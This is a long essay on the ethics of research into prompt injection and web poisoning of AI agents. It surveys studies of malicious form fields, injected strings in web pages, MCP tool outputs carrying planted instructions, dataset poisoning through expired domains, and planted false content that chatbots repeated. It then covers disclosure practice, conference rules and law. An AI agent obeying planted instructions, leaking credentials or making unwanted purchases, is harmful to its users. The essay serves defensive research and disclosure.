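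The test pages came from Mind2Web, a public dataset of tasks on 137 real websites that includes saved copies of the pages. Liao and colleagues chose 177 steps in which the agent had to enter personal information. They invented this information and added the malicious field only to the saved pages. Their ethics statement explains that because they used offline data, they did not need to attack live sites.

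The most successful version, which placed the field just above the real one, captured the information in 70 per cent of steps when the agent ran on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The same kind of field at the very bottom of the page captured it in only 4 per cent of steps.

These rates apply to an agent that has already reached the form on a compromised site. The researchers started each test at the chosen step and filled in the agent's earlier actions, so the results don't show how often it would have got that far on its own. Because the tests used saved pages, they also don't show whether the site's owner would have noticed the malicious code.

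*Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (Johnson, Pham and Le, 2025) reports high success rates "across real websites". The researchers used Browser Gym, an open-source program that opens a page in a browser, converts the page's code into a simpler outline and gives the outline to a model. They inserted a string of text into the outline, at a point where an attacker might control the page. An algorithm had tuned the string to make Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, take a particular action.

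Johnson and colleagues did this with only five pages, each from a different site, including Google Translate and chess.com. They tested each string with 200 different user instructions, and the lowest success rate on any site was 83 per cent. The strings failed on the two other models the researchers tried.

According to this description, the text was changed after the page had loaded and before it reached the model. Johnson and colleagues describe no change to a live page, but they don't explicitly say that they made none.

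To study password theft, they added a box that stood in for a malicious browser extension to copies of login pages. They tuned the string on eight pages and tested it on eleven others. The agent gave away the username or the password on six of the eleven, and both on three. The researchers left this scenario off their public demonstration site because of the harm it could do.

Their other scenarios show why it matters whether an agent's actions reach a live site. In one, the agent clicks a banner advertisement on a small company's page. Running this test hundreds of times on the live page could cost an advertiser money for clicks that no customer made.

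### Testing a live service with a harmless marker

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether live services will pass an outsider's text to an agent, which saved pages can't show. The tests covered MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services such as GitHub and Slack using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each server offers the agent a set of tools, such as one that reads a bug report.

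The obvious test is to post an attack on the service and see whether the tool returns it, but other people's agents might read the attack first. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by splitting the test into two stages. In the first, they used only a marker, a fixed string with no meaning:

1. They identified a place where an outsider could write text that the tool might return, such as the body of a bug report or the description of a label.
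2. They created their own example on the live service and put the marker in it.
3. They ran the tool with ordinary settings and checked whether the marker appeared in its output.

If it did, they moved on to the second stage, which took place entirely on their own machine:

1. They ran the tool again with the MCP server in an isolated local environment.
2. When the marker arrived from the live service, they replaced it with attack text inside the server program.
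3. They checked whether the attack text came out of the server in a form that could still work as an instruction.

They removed the marker from the live service after the test. At no point did the service hold any attack text.

On GitHub, a visitor to the researchers' own project could have found a bug report containing a meaningless string. The attack text existed only between the local server program and its output.

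Zhang and colleagues tested a sample of 177 tools from 20 widely used servers. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an outsider could control the source, the tool retrieved that source in realistic use, and the text it returned could still carry instructions. A tool that returned only a number would fail the last condition. They confirmed 95 tools as vulnerable.

The researchers left out tools that needed a subscription they lacked and tools they could not test safely, for example because a test would have deleted someone else's data or published something in a public index. The other 82 tools therefore include some untested ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that the 82 are safe.

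Zhang and colleagues define a vulnerability as an open path from the outsider to the agent, whether or not the model obeys the injected text, because obedience depends on the model and on the wording of the attack. The figure of 95 is therefore not an attack success rate either. An agent built on a resistant model might use all 95 tools and ignore every injection.

The researchers tested one attack from start to finish, using made-up login data and a webpage, agent and browser that they controlled. When they asked the agent to summarize the page, it followed a planted instruction and sent the login data to their server.

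The marker protocol can't show whether GitHub or Slack would accept a real attack. Either site might accept a meaningless string but block suspicious wording, and the researchers couldn't check this without posting the attack. They also pointed each tool at the marker themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often an ordinary user's agent would come across it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't involve contacting any service. A language model reads each tool's public description and predicts whether an outsider's text could get through. It identified 94 of the 95 confirmed tools, at an average cost of $1.65 per server. However, it flagged 143 of the 177 tools, and flagging every tool would have found all 95. When people compared its predicted attacks with the tools' source code, they judged about a quarter implausible. The method is a cheap way to decide where to place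 markers, but it isn't a substitute for placing them.

### Buying expired domains

An earlier study of training-data poisoning also kept the live test separate from the attack. In 2022 many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training a model on one had to download the pictures from those addresses. If a domain name had expired, an attacker could buy it and supply different pictures.

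In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01 per cent of a dataset of about 400 million images. This control would matter only if people were still downloading the images, which the researchers couldn't check offline.

The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged incoming requests. Their server answered every image request with a 404 (not found) error. People downloading the datasets lost nothing, because the images had already disappeared when the domains expired. The researchers stored visitors' IP addresses only in scrambled form.

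Carlini and colleagues could have poisoned more than 800 dataset downloads in six months. They counted a download only if one visitor requested at least 90 per cent of the pictures listed at their six domains for a dataset, including at least one from each domain.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test of the poisoning itself, which the researchers ran on their own computers. They replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of a dataset, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model on it. The model misidentified the targeted image in 60 per cent of trials.

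The live test posed the most risk to owners who had let a domain expire by mistake. Carlini and colleagues put a notice on each domain that explained the study and offered to return the domain, but nobody contacted them. They also told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem. Six of the datasets now use a check for whether an image has changed since the maintainers first listed it.

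The researchers also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack, which their purchases couldn't show. They planted nothing for this search. In one dataset they found a single suspicious domain, which a speculator had bought to show advertisements, and in another they found none.

### The hot dog champion

Some people have published false content on the live web to see what chatbots would do with it. In early 2026, a search-marketing expert told Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, that a single article could change chatbots' answers. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), Germain spent 20 minutes writing one for his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited an invented championship in South Dakota and put him first.

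He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google both told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

Germain took some care to limit the harm. The other journalists in the ranking either had given permission or were fictional. He also chose not to call himself the best technology reporter, because that might have been unethical.

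The main weakness of the experiment is that the article had almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches on the topic. The test shows that a chatbot may accept the claims of the only page on a subject, but it provides little evidence about a question like "best electric kettle", for which thousands of pages compete. The obscure topic made the experiment harmless, because few people would ever see the false answer, but it also limited what the experiment could show, because it made the article easy to find.

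Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later tried to take the title with an article about a more recent contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his story, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, reporting on the first experiment interfered with the second, and a researcher who wants to repeat a live test has to do so before publishing the result or use a new topic.

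The clean-up was also incomplete. Germain had published a second page about invented police officers who were good at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American host searched for them during the interview, Google's summary described two of them as real.

Germain found companies whose own promotional pages were already influencing chatbots' answers about health and personal finance, so he didn't need to plant anything on these serious topics. Those examples are better evidence of a danger to the public than his hot dog experiment, and collecting them misled nobody.

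### An invented disease

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to computer screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints, which are research papers that have not been peer reviewed.

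The team filled the preprints with clues that they were fake. The lead author's name means "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint states that the whole paper is made up. These clues don't protect someone who asks a chatbot about sore eyes, because that person sees only the chatbot's answer and not the papers.

By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania a rare condition, and Google's Gemini was explaining its cause. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions that described symptoms without naming the disease, so the experiment could have misled patients who had never heard of it. Some chatbots advised users to see an eye specialist, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*. That advice is fairly safe, but a false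 diagnosis could distract someone from the real cause of their symptoms.

The experiment can't show which of the four planted items caused the answers. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April 2024 and the second to several weeks later. If those dates are right, most of the chatbots' answers from April probably came from the blog posts.

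It's also unclear whether the chatbots had learned about the disease in training or found it through a web search. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shapes a model's answers. But developers usually take months to train and release a model, so answers that appeared within weeks more likely came from searches. The team could have separated these explanations by giving each item a different invented symptom and asking the same models about the disease with web search on and off.

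The false information also spread to places the team didn't control. Other scientists cited the preprints, apparently without reading them, and the journal Cureus retracted a paper for doing so. The preprint server has removed both preprints. Even so, Straight Arrow News reports that two years later Perplexity was still describing bixonimania as an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up. OpenAI and Google replied that their newer models are more reliable than the ones that repeated the claim.

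In *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) asks whether the team should have left the preprints online. Removing them sooner would have helped, but wouldn't have removed the claim from papers that cited them. Before a live test, researchers should therefore set a date for taking the content down and assume that copies will survive.

They could also get much of the same evidence from honest content. Suppose that researchers publish an accurate comparison of electric kettles containing a unique, harmless phrase. They then send their own agents to search for kettles, and the phrase turns up in five searches out of 100. In a separate offline test, a false version of the page changes 40 per cent of the agents' answers. The estimated overall success rate is

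0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2 per cent

All these numbers are invented. The estimate assumes that a false page would rank as well as the accurate one, which might be wrong if search engines filter out spam or other sites link to accurate pages more often. This makes the estimate uncertain, but producing it doesn't give anyone bad advice about kettles.

### Which sites to name

Naming a site run by attackers lets browser makers, search engines and agent developers block it. Before naming a site, researchers should make sure the attackers own it, because attackers also break into legitimate sites. They should print the date next to the address, since domains change hands and a later owner may be innocent. They should also write the address so it doesn't work as a link, because an agent that reads the paper might otherwise follow it.

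The main effect of naming an innocent site is often to show attackers where to post. The owner may be unable to fix the weakness. For example, a shop that displays reviews exactly as customers wrote them is working as intended, and the fault may lie with agents that obey instructions in the reviews.

Naming a vulnerable site or tool helps attackers more when the weakness is rare. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that 54 per cent of the tools they sampled were vulnerable, so an attacker picking from that sample at random would need about two tries to find one. If only one shop in 100 passed on reviews unchanged, an attacker would need about 100 tries on average, and publishing the shop's name would save nearly all of them.

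Zhang and colleagues name all 20 servers and give the exact version of the code they tested, so that others can repeat the study. They plan to release the detailed attack scenarios only after the developers have fixed the problems. In two cases, however, they name the tool and describe the attack. One is their full attack on login data, which they reported to the tool's maintainer. The other is a possible attack through a Slack tool, which nobody can test without a paid workspace and special permissions.

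Some sites appear in papers only as examples. Liao and colleagues found no weakness in GameStop's website, but a reader who saw only the paper's figure might think that GameStop had leaked customers' details. An invented brand would have illustrated the attack equally well without this risk. A caption explaining that the page was an altered copy would also have prevented the misunderstanding.

Leaving a website's name out of a paper doesn't always hide which site it is. A reader can find a shop by searching for a review quoted in the paper. Screenshots and unusual product names can also identify the site.

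### A shop whose reviews reach agents

Suppose a researcher suspects that attackers could plant instructions for shopping agents in an online kitchen shop's reviews. The shop and all the numbers are invented.

A researcher first saves a product page and adds a malicious review to her copy, telling AI agents to put a second kettle in the basket. One popular agent does so in 24 of 40 runs. This shows that the agent is vulnerable to such a review, but the attack might still fail on the live shop, which might shorten reviews or show them only when someone clicks on a tab.

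She therefore asks the shop for permission to run a test. (If it refuses or never answers, what she may do next is partly a legal question.) The shop sets up a product listing that other customers can't see, and she posts a review there containing a meaningless word. She then gives the agent an ordinary shopping task 40 times. Whenever the word is about to reach the agent, software on her computer replaces it with the malicious instruction.

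The agent reads the instruction in the review in 20 of the 40 runs. In the others, it makes its choice without opening the reviews. It obeys in 12 of the 20 runs in which it reads the instruction, so the overall success rate is 30 per cent (12 of 40). With so few runs, the true rate for tasks like these could easily be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. The researcher empties the basket after each run and deletes the review after the last one.

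She still doesn't know whether the shop's moderators would have accepted the malicious review. The shop can check this itself on a private copy of its website.

The shop and the agent's developer can each fix part of the problem, so the researcher reports it to both. The two need different information, and the public needs less than either of them.

| | To the shop | To the agent's developer | In the paper |
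|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness | Reviews reach agents unchanged | The agent obeys instructions in reviews | Both, described in general terms |
| The attack text | Included, for testing the moderation | Included, with records of every run | Described but not quoted |
| The results | All the rates | All the rates, with the agent's version | All the rates, with the agent's version |
| The shop's name | Already known | Only if the developer needs it to reproduce the attack | Left out |
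| The agent's name | Included | Already known | Included once the developer has had time to respond |

The paper names the agent because its users can switch to another one or turn off its access to their accounts. It calls the shop "an online retailer" and includes no screenshots. It also says that the shop gave permission and that the live site held only a harmless word, which the researcher has removed.

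If a researcher finds a vulnerability in an online shop whose software thousands of other shops use, she should report it to the software's maker as well as the shop. The paper should not name the software until there is a fix, because attackers could use the name to find the other shops.

If she finds a malicious review, posted by someone else, that sends agents to a fake payment site, she should tell the shop the same day and say exactly where the review is. She should also report the payment site to the services that maintain browser blocklists, and she can name it in the paper.

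If the shop removes the review, she still has no need to name the shop. If it refuses, agents will keep reading the review, and shoppers can avoid the danger only if they know which shop to avoid. That gives her a good reason to name it, even though some attackers will read the warning too. Customers whose agents have already paid the scammers also need to know about the scam, and she can't contact them because only the shop has their details.

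## Who decides what is published

In the kitchen shop example, the researcher alone decided to leave the shop's name out of her paper. Authors usually make such decisions because they have the files and can put them online whenever they like. But the agent's developer may want her to wait, a conference can reject her paper over what she releases or withholds, and in some countries her legal protection depends on what she publishes.

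### Competing claims

Authors can argue that they know the attack best. They have seen which versions failed, so they can tell which details would save an attacker the most work. Before FORGE was published, for example, probably only Pan and colleagues knew how much stronger their attack became when the planted documents cited each other. Authors also have to defend their results, which is easier if readers can check them. However, they get credit for a striking attack, and most of the harm falls on other people.

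Vendors know things outsiders can't see, such as which of their products share a weakness and when a fix will reach users. Brave learned only after publishing that Comet was still vulnerable to similar attacks. But vendors also have a reason to play down flaws to protect their reputations, and they can't represent people who use a competitor's agent with the same weakness.

Conference reviewers usually have no stake in the product or the paper, and they have read many similar papers. They can also reject a paper. Their main disadvantage is that they see the work after the experiments are over, and often after the authors have posted a preprint.

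Lawmakers can claim to act for everyone, including shoppers who have never heard of prompt injection. Laws also bind people who would ignore a conference's rules. But lawmakers have to write them in general terms, often years before anyone thinks of a particular attack.

### The Menlo principles

Many conferences refer authors to *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues, 2012), an ethical framework for computer research funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It takes three principles from the 1979 Belmont Report, an American guide to medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth on law and the public interest. The last column of the table applies all four principles to a study of poisoned reviews.

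| Principle | What it asks of researchers | In a study of poisoned reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Get informed consent, and consider people whom the research affects indirectly | Keep fake reviews away from strangers' agents |
| Beneficence | Assess harms and benefits, then reduce the harms and increase the benefits | Publish a defence, and withhold any reviews that would help attackers more than developers |
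| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits fairly | Avoid making one named shop pay for a warning that helps everyone else |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and results, and be accountable | Explain how the tests worked, what is missing from the release and why |

*The Menlo Report* covers more than traditional research ethics, which protects the people whom researchers study. A test in which software agents read fake reviews on a private server has no human subjects, so a university ethics board might not examine it. The report asks whether the research could harm anyone, including people who never took part. It lists malicious actors among the stakeholders and tells researchers to consider how such people might use the published results. It also notes that the balance of harm and benefit changes over time, because attackers may exploit a flaw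 faster than developers can fix it.

The principles can conflict. Openness about methods is a reason to release the fake reviews, but avoiding harm may be a reason to withhold them. *The Menlo Report* doesn't rank the principles, but it does state that researchers should weigh the risks against the benefits to society, not to themselves, so a student's need for a well-cited paper doesn't justify releasing a dangerous tool.

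The original framework also had no means of enforcement. EPIC (2012), a privacy group, urged the Department of Homeland Security to follow federal privacy laws instead of adopting unenforceable principles. Conferences have since given the principles some force, because they can reject papers.

### What conferences ask for

USENIX, an association that runs one of the leading security conferences, had the most detailed rules in 2026. Every paper needed an ethics appendix, normally based on a stakeholder analysis. Authors had to consider everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, now or later, and describe the harms they had reduced and those that remained. They also had to justify doing the research and, separately, publishing it. Under the guidelines, acting ethically can mean dropping a study or leaving a finished one unpublished.

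*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) concentrates on the first step, identifying the stakeholders, and gives worked examples. For the kitchen shop, they would include the shop, its customers, rival sellers, the agent's developer, everyone who uses the agent elsewhere, and possible attackers. Permission from the shop isn't enough, because the shop can agree to a test of its own reviews but can't accept a risk on behalf of other shops' customers.

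For its 2027 conference, USENIX strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. It expects most papers to use established methods and need little ethical analysis. It wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on research with new or serious risks. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, has moved in the other direction. In 2026 it required an ethics section but let authors write "None". For 2027 it still accepts "None" but encourages authors to explain how they reached that answer. It also says that authors who develop a new attack or tool should discuss in detail whether and how people could use it for harm.

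Other conferences require less. ACM SIGSAC's *Call for Papers* for CCS 2026 requires an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, and ASIACCS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 has a similar condition.

| Conference | Ethics statement | What it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Required | Stakeholders, reduced and remaining harms, reasons for doing and publishing the research |
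| USENIX Security 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Ethical considerations and implications, with the 2026 guidelines as a reference |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026 | Required, but can say "None" | Relevant ethical disclosures |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required, but can say "None" | Includes possible harmful uses of new attacks and tools |
| CCS 2026 | Required if the paper may raise concerns | Risks, benefits and steps to reduce harm |
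| ASIACCS 2027 | Expected if the paper may raise concerns | The concerns and how the authors dealt with them |

ACM CCS tells authors that approval from a university ethics board is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. USENIX says in its 2026 guidelines that such boards can't be expected to understand security research well. It also rejects the argument that a procedure is acceptable because an earlier paper used it. A procedure that was acceptable in a study of GPT-4V, for instance, might be too risky now that agents can spend their users' money.

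These rules can also push authors to release more. USENIX expects authors to make their code and data public when it accepts a paper. In its call for 2026 artifacts (the files that support a paper), USENIX says it will reject accepted papers whose authors withhold these files without a satisfactory reason. The 2026 rules do allow authors to withhold material that attackers could use before anyone has deployed defences, and the 2027 rules accept "adversarial risk" as a reason. An author who wants to restrict a set of poisoned pages therefore has to justify doing so.

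The 2026 USENIX guidelines expect authors to report a vulnerability to vendors as soon as they discover it, unless they have strong reasons to wait. The IEEE symposium requires them to report it by the deadline for replying to reviewers. Neither rule defines what counts as a vulnerability in an AI agent.

### How reviewers use their power

Conference ethics committees make recommendations about papers, but the conference's chairs make the final decision. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, studied 99 calls for papers from four leading security conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of them senior. Committee heads told them that the process starts when an ordinary reviewer flags a paper. One or two committee members then read it, question the authors and make a recommendation.

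A paper with a dangerous release plan can pass review if its reviewers look only at the technical work. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers that nobody has flagged.

Strict enforcement has had mixed results. USENIX made ethics sections compulsory in 2025 and rejected more than 20 per cent of the papers in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of interviewees said writing such a section helped them think about their research. But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers, and some authors had a language model write theirs. A copied or generated section can meet the rule even if nobody has thought about who might misuse the work.

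Rejecting a paper doesn't keep its attack secret. One person had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds, and authors can post a preprint whatever reviewers decide. Two of the researchers argued that papers published elsewhere have little impact. That may be true for an author's career, but attackers can use a working payload wherever it was published.

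The 20 interviews can't show how common any of these opinions are, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part.

### What authors of hacking-agent papers report

Happe and Cito examined what authors do when they make most of these decisions themselves. For the 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation*, they reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced autonomous hacking agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks on computer systems. Happe classified the papers, two language models classified them again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

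They found that 57 per cent of the papers recognised dual use, meaning that attackers as well as defenders could use the work. Only 15 per cent reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code, disclosing a vulnerability or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Precautions to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment were described in 91 per cent of the papers, but these don't protect anyone once the code is public.

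Half of the papers released code or offensive prompts. Only 7 per cent explicitly withheld the code or restricted access to it for security reasons, while 43 per cent didn't mention whether it was available. Authors who released material recognised dual use more often than the others (70 against 44 per cent), and more of them offered countermeasures, including general security advice (41 against 26 per cent), so they weren't necessarily careless.

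The gap between recognising a risk and acting on it depends on what counts as action. If general advice counts, the share of papers with a countermeasure rises from 15 to 33 per cent. Happe and Cito also calculated an upper limit of 70 per cent by treating every unexplained absence of code as a deliberate precaution. The true figure is probably well below this, since many researchers do not release code simply because tidying it up takes time.

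The audit is only indirect evidence about web-poisoning research. A hacking agent is a complete tool that someone can use against new targets, so it is more like an attack generator such as MUZZLE than a set of fake reviews. Happe and Cito also excluded benchmarks, and many web-poisoning studies, including StakeBench, are benchmarks. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, whereas web-poisoning researchers often find weaknesses in named products and can report them to the vendor.

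Most of the papers also predate the 2026 conference rules, so the audit can't show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito expect them to have limited effect, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing stakeholders and harms without reducing any harm. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and help for defenders. They also want authors to consider how better models could change the risk. Only two of the 54 papers mentioned that future models would make their agents easier to misuse, although this is one of the main concerns about publishing attack generators.

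Nine papers (17 per cent) described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned reporting this to the model's developer. A similar oversight can occur in web-poisoning research when authors use a commercial model to write fake pages. That model's developer may also be able to prevent misuse, even if other companies make the agents that read the pages.

### When a vendor says the report is out of scope

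Vendors influence publication partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The terms of each bounty define which flaws qualify. When Google opened a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, it included attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak private data, but excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content a model generates. The safety bounty that OpenAI announced in March 2026 similarly covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks an agent and makes it do something harmful or reveal a user's information.

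Terms like these suit indirect prompt injection better than evidence poisoning. If a planted comment makes an agent send someone's login code to a stranger, the harm is easy to demonstrate. It is harder to demonstrate when a false safety complaint makes an agent recommend a different tour company, because the agent has leaked nothing and done roughly what its user asked. A vendor can reasonably argue that bounties should be for flaws its engineers can reproduce and fix, and that almost any assistant will sometimes rely on a false review. But users can still lose money through attacks that don't qualify for a bounty.

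A researcher whose report is rejected can first check whether the vendor understood it. Opera's system rejected Brave's report because it lacked written steps, but the flaw did need a fix. She can also add evidence of how the attack affects a user, such as a record of an unwanted purchase. If the weakness affects many companies, USENIX's 2026 guidelines suggest contacting an organisation that coordinates disclosure, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

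If the vendor still refuses to act, the researcher can follow Project Zero's practice and publish the finding with her assessment of the vendor's answer, without releasing the payloads. She should read the bounty programme's terms before sending anything, since some programmes pay only if the finding stays confidential.

### Legal protection for testing

The kitchen shop might refuse to let the researcher test its reviews. If she went ahead in the United States, the main law to consider would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research, which it defined as testing designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve security. The policy gives her some reassurance, but it doesn't bind state prosecutors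 or stop the shop from suing her.

Posting a meaningless word from an ordinary customer account is much milder than breaking into a server, though it may still breach the shop's terms of service. Under USENIX's 2026 guidelines, authors should have weighed the risks before breaking such terms. Approval from an ethics board doesn't settle whether the research is legal. *The Menlo Report* notes that a board can waive the ethical requirement for consent while privacy and trespass laws still require it.

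Since 2023, Belgian law has protected people from prosecution for looking for vulnerabilities in Belgian systems without permission, if they meet certain conditions. They must not intend harm or do more than the test requires, and they must promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They also can't publish details of the vulnerability without the centre's agreement.

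Belgian researchers thus get firmer protection than American ones, but a public body can decide when they publish. This arrangement may work well for a flaw in one company's website. It's less clear how it would apply to a weakness shared by agents around the world, or whether an agent's reliance on false reviews would count as a vulnerability at all.

Governments have also tried to control attack tools. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and related technology, added software for breaking into computers to their list of controlled exports. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the change hindered ordinary security work, such as sharing vulnerabilities across borders and running international bug bounties. After researchers and major companies protested, the United States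 declined to adopt the rule as first written, and negotiators narrowed it. An export rule broad enough to cover every prompt-injection generator could cause the same problems, since defenders also share these tools across borders.

### Review before publication

Happe and colleagues suggest following the example of biology, where some institutions give extra scrutiny to research that others could misuse for biological warfare. Before researchers publish a new offensive AI system, review boards would judge how much it might help attackers. For the most dangerous systems, such as a model that can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, the proposal would rule out open publication and allow tests only in isolated environments.

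The best reason for such boards is that publication can't be undone. Authors have an interest in publishing, and conference reviewers often see a paper only after it is online. A board could examine the release plan while it can still be changed.

Biology is an imperfect precedent, however. Happe and colleagues point out that setting up a biological laboratory is expensive, which limits who can misuse a published method. Language models are cheap and widely available, so withholding a paper on web poisoning would stop fewer people.

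A board could also delay defenders. Some vendors have fixed agent flaws within days, and disclosure deadlines are falling towards 30 days. If a board took two months to approve a paper, developers who did not receive the original report would wait longer for a warning than the vendor had to fix the flaw.

Expertise may be the harder problem. *The Menlo Report* warned in 2012 that ethics boards with little knowledge of computing might wrongly treat risky studies as exempt from review. They might also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a board reviews 200 papers, of which 10 would do more harm than good if their authors released everything. The board stops eight of the 10 but misjudges one in ten of the other 190, so it also stops 19 papers that it should have approved. Fewer than a third of the 27 papers it stops are dangerous. If better-informed members misjudged only one in fifty, they would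 wrongly stop about four, and two thirds of the papers they stopped would be dangerous. (All these numbers are invented.)

The researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed strongly supported adding outside ethics experts to conference committees, though finding such members would be difficult. USENIX has paired philosophers with technical reviewers. The interviewees also liked the idea of one committee for all four leading conferences, but doubted that enough people would have time to serve on it. Three junior researchers wanted advice before starting a study, but an earlier advice service closed because few people used it. According to a senior researcher, the researchers who most need advice may not realise that their work raises an ethical question.

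Hantke and colleagues propose a shared body that would set common policies and advise on difficult studies at the design stage. This would avoid much of the delay, because researchers could agree on a release plan while still running experiments. Advice could also help an author who had never considered how others might misuse a payload generator, though it wouldn't stop one determined to publish.

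If a board had the power to delay publication, it could delay only the attack materials, such as the generator or the full set of poisoned pages. Researchers could publish the finding and the defence immediately, while the board considered the rest. Developers would get their warning on time, and a mistaken decision would delay only the part of the release that is hardest to take back.

USENIX's 2027 rules already let authors show reviewers attack materials in confidence and state which of them will never become public. Reviewers can then check a result like FORGE's against the original documents without putting those documents online. However, reviewers need time to run the tests, and the arrangement doesn't help a developer who wants to try the attack on a different agent.
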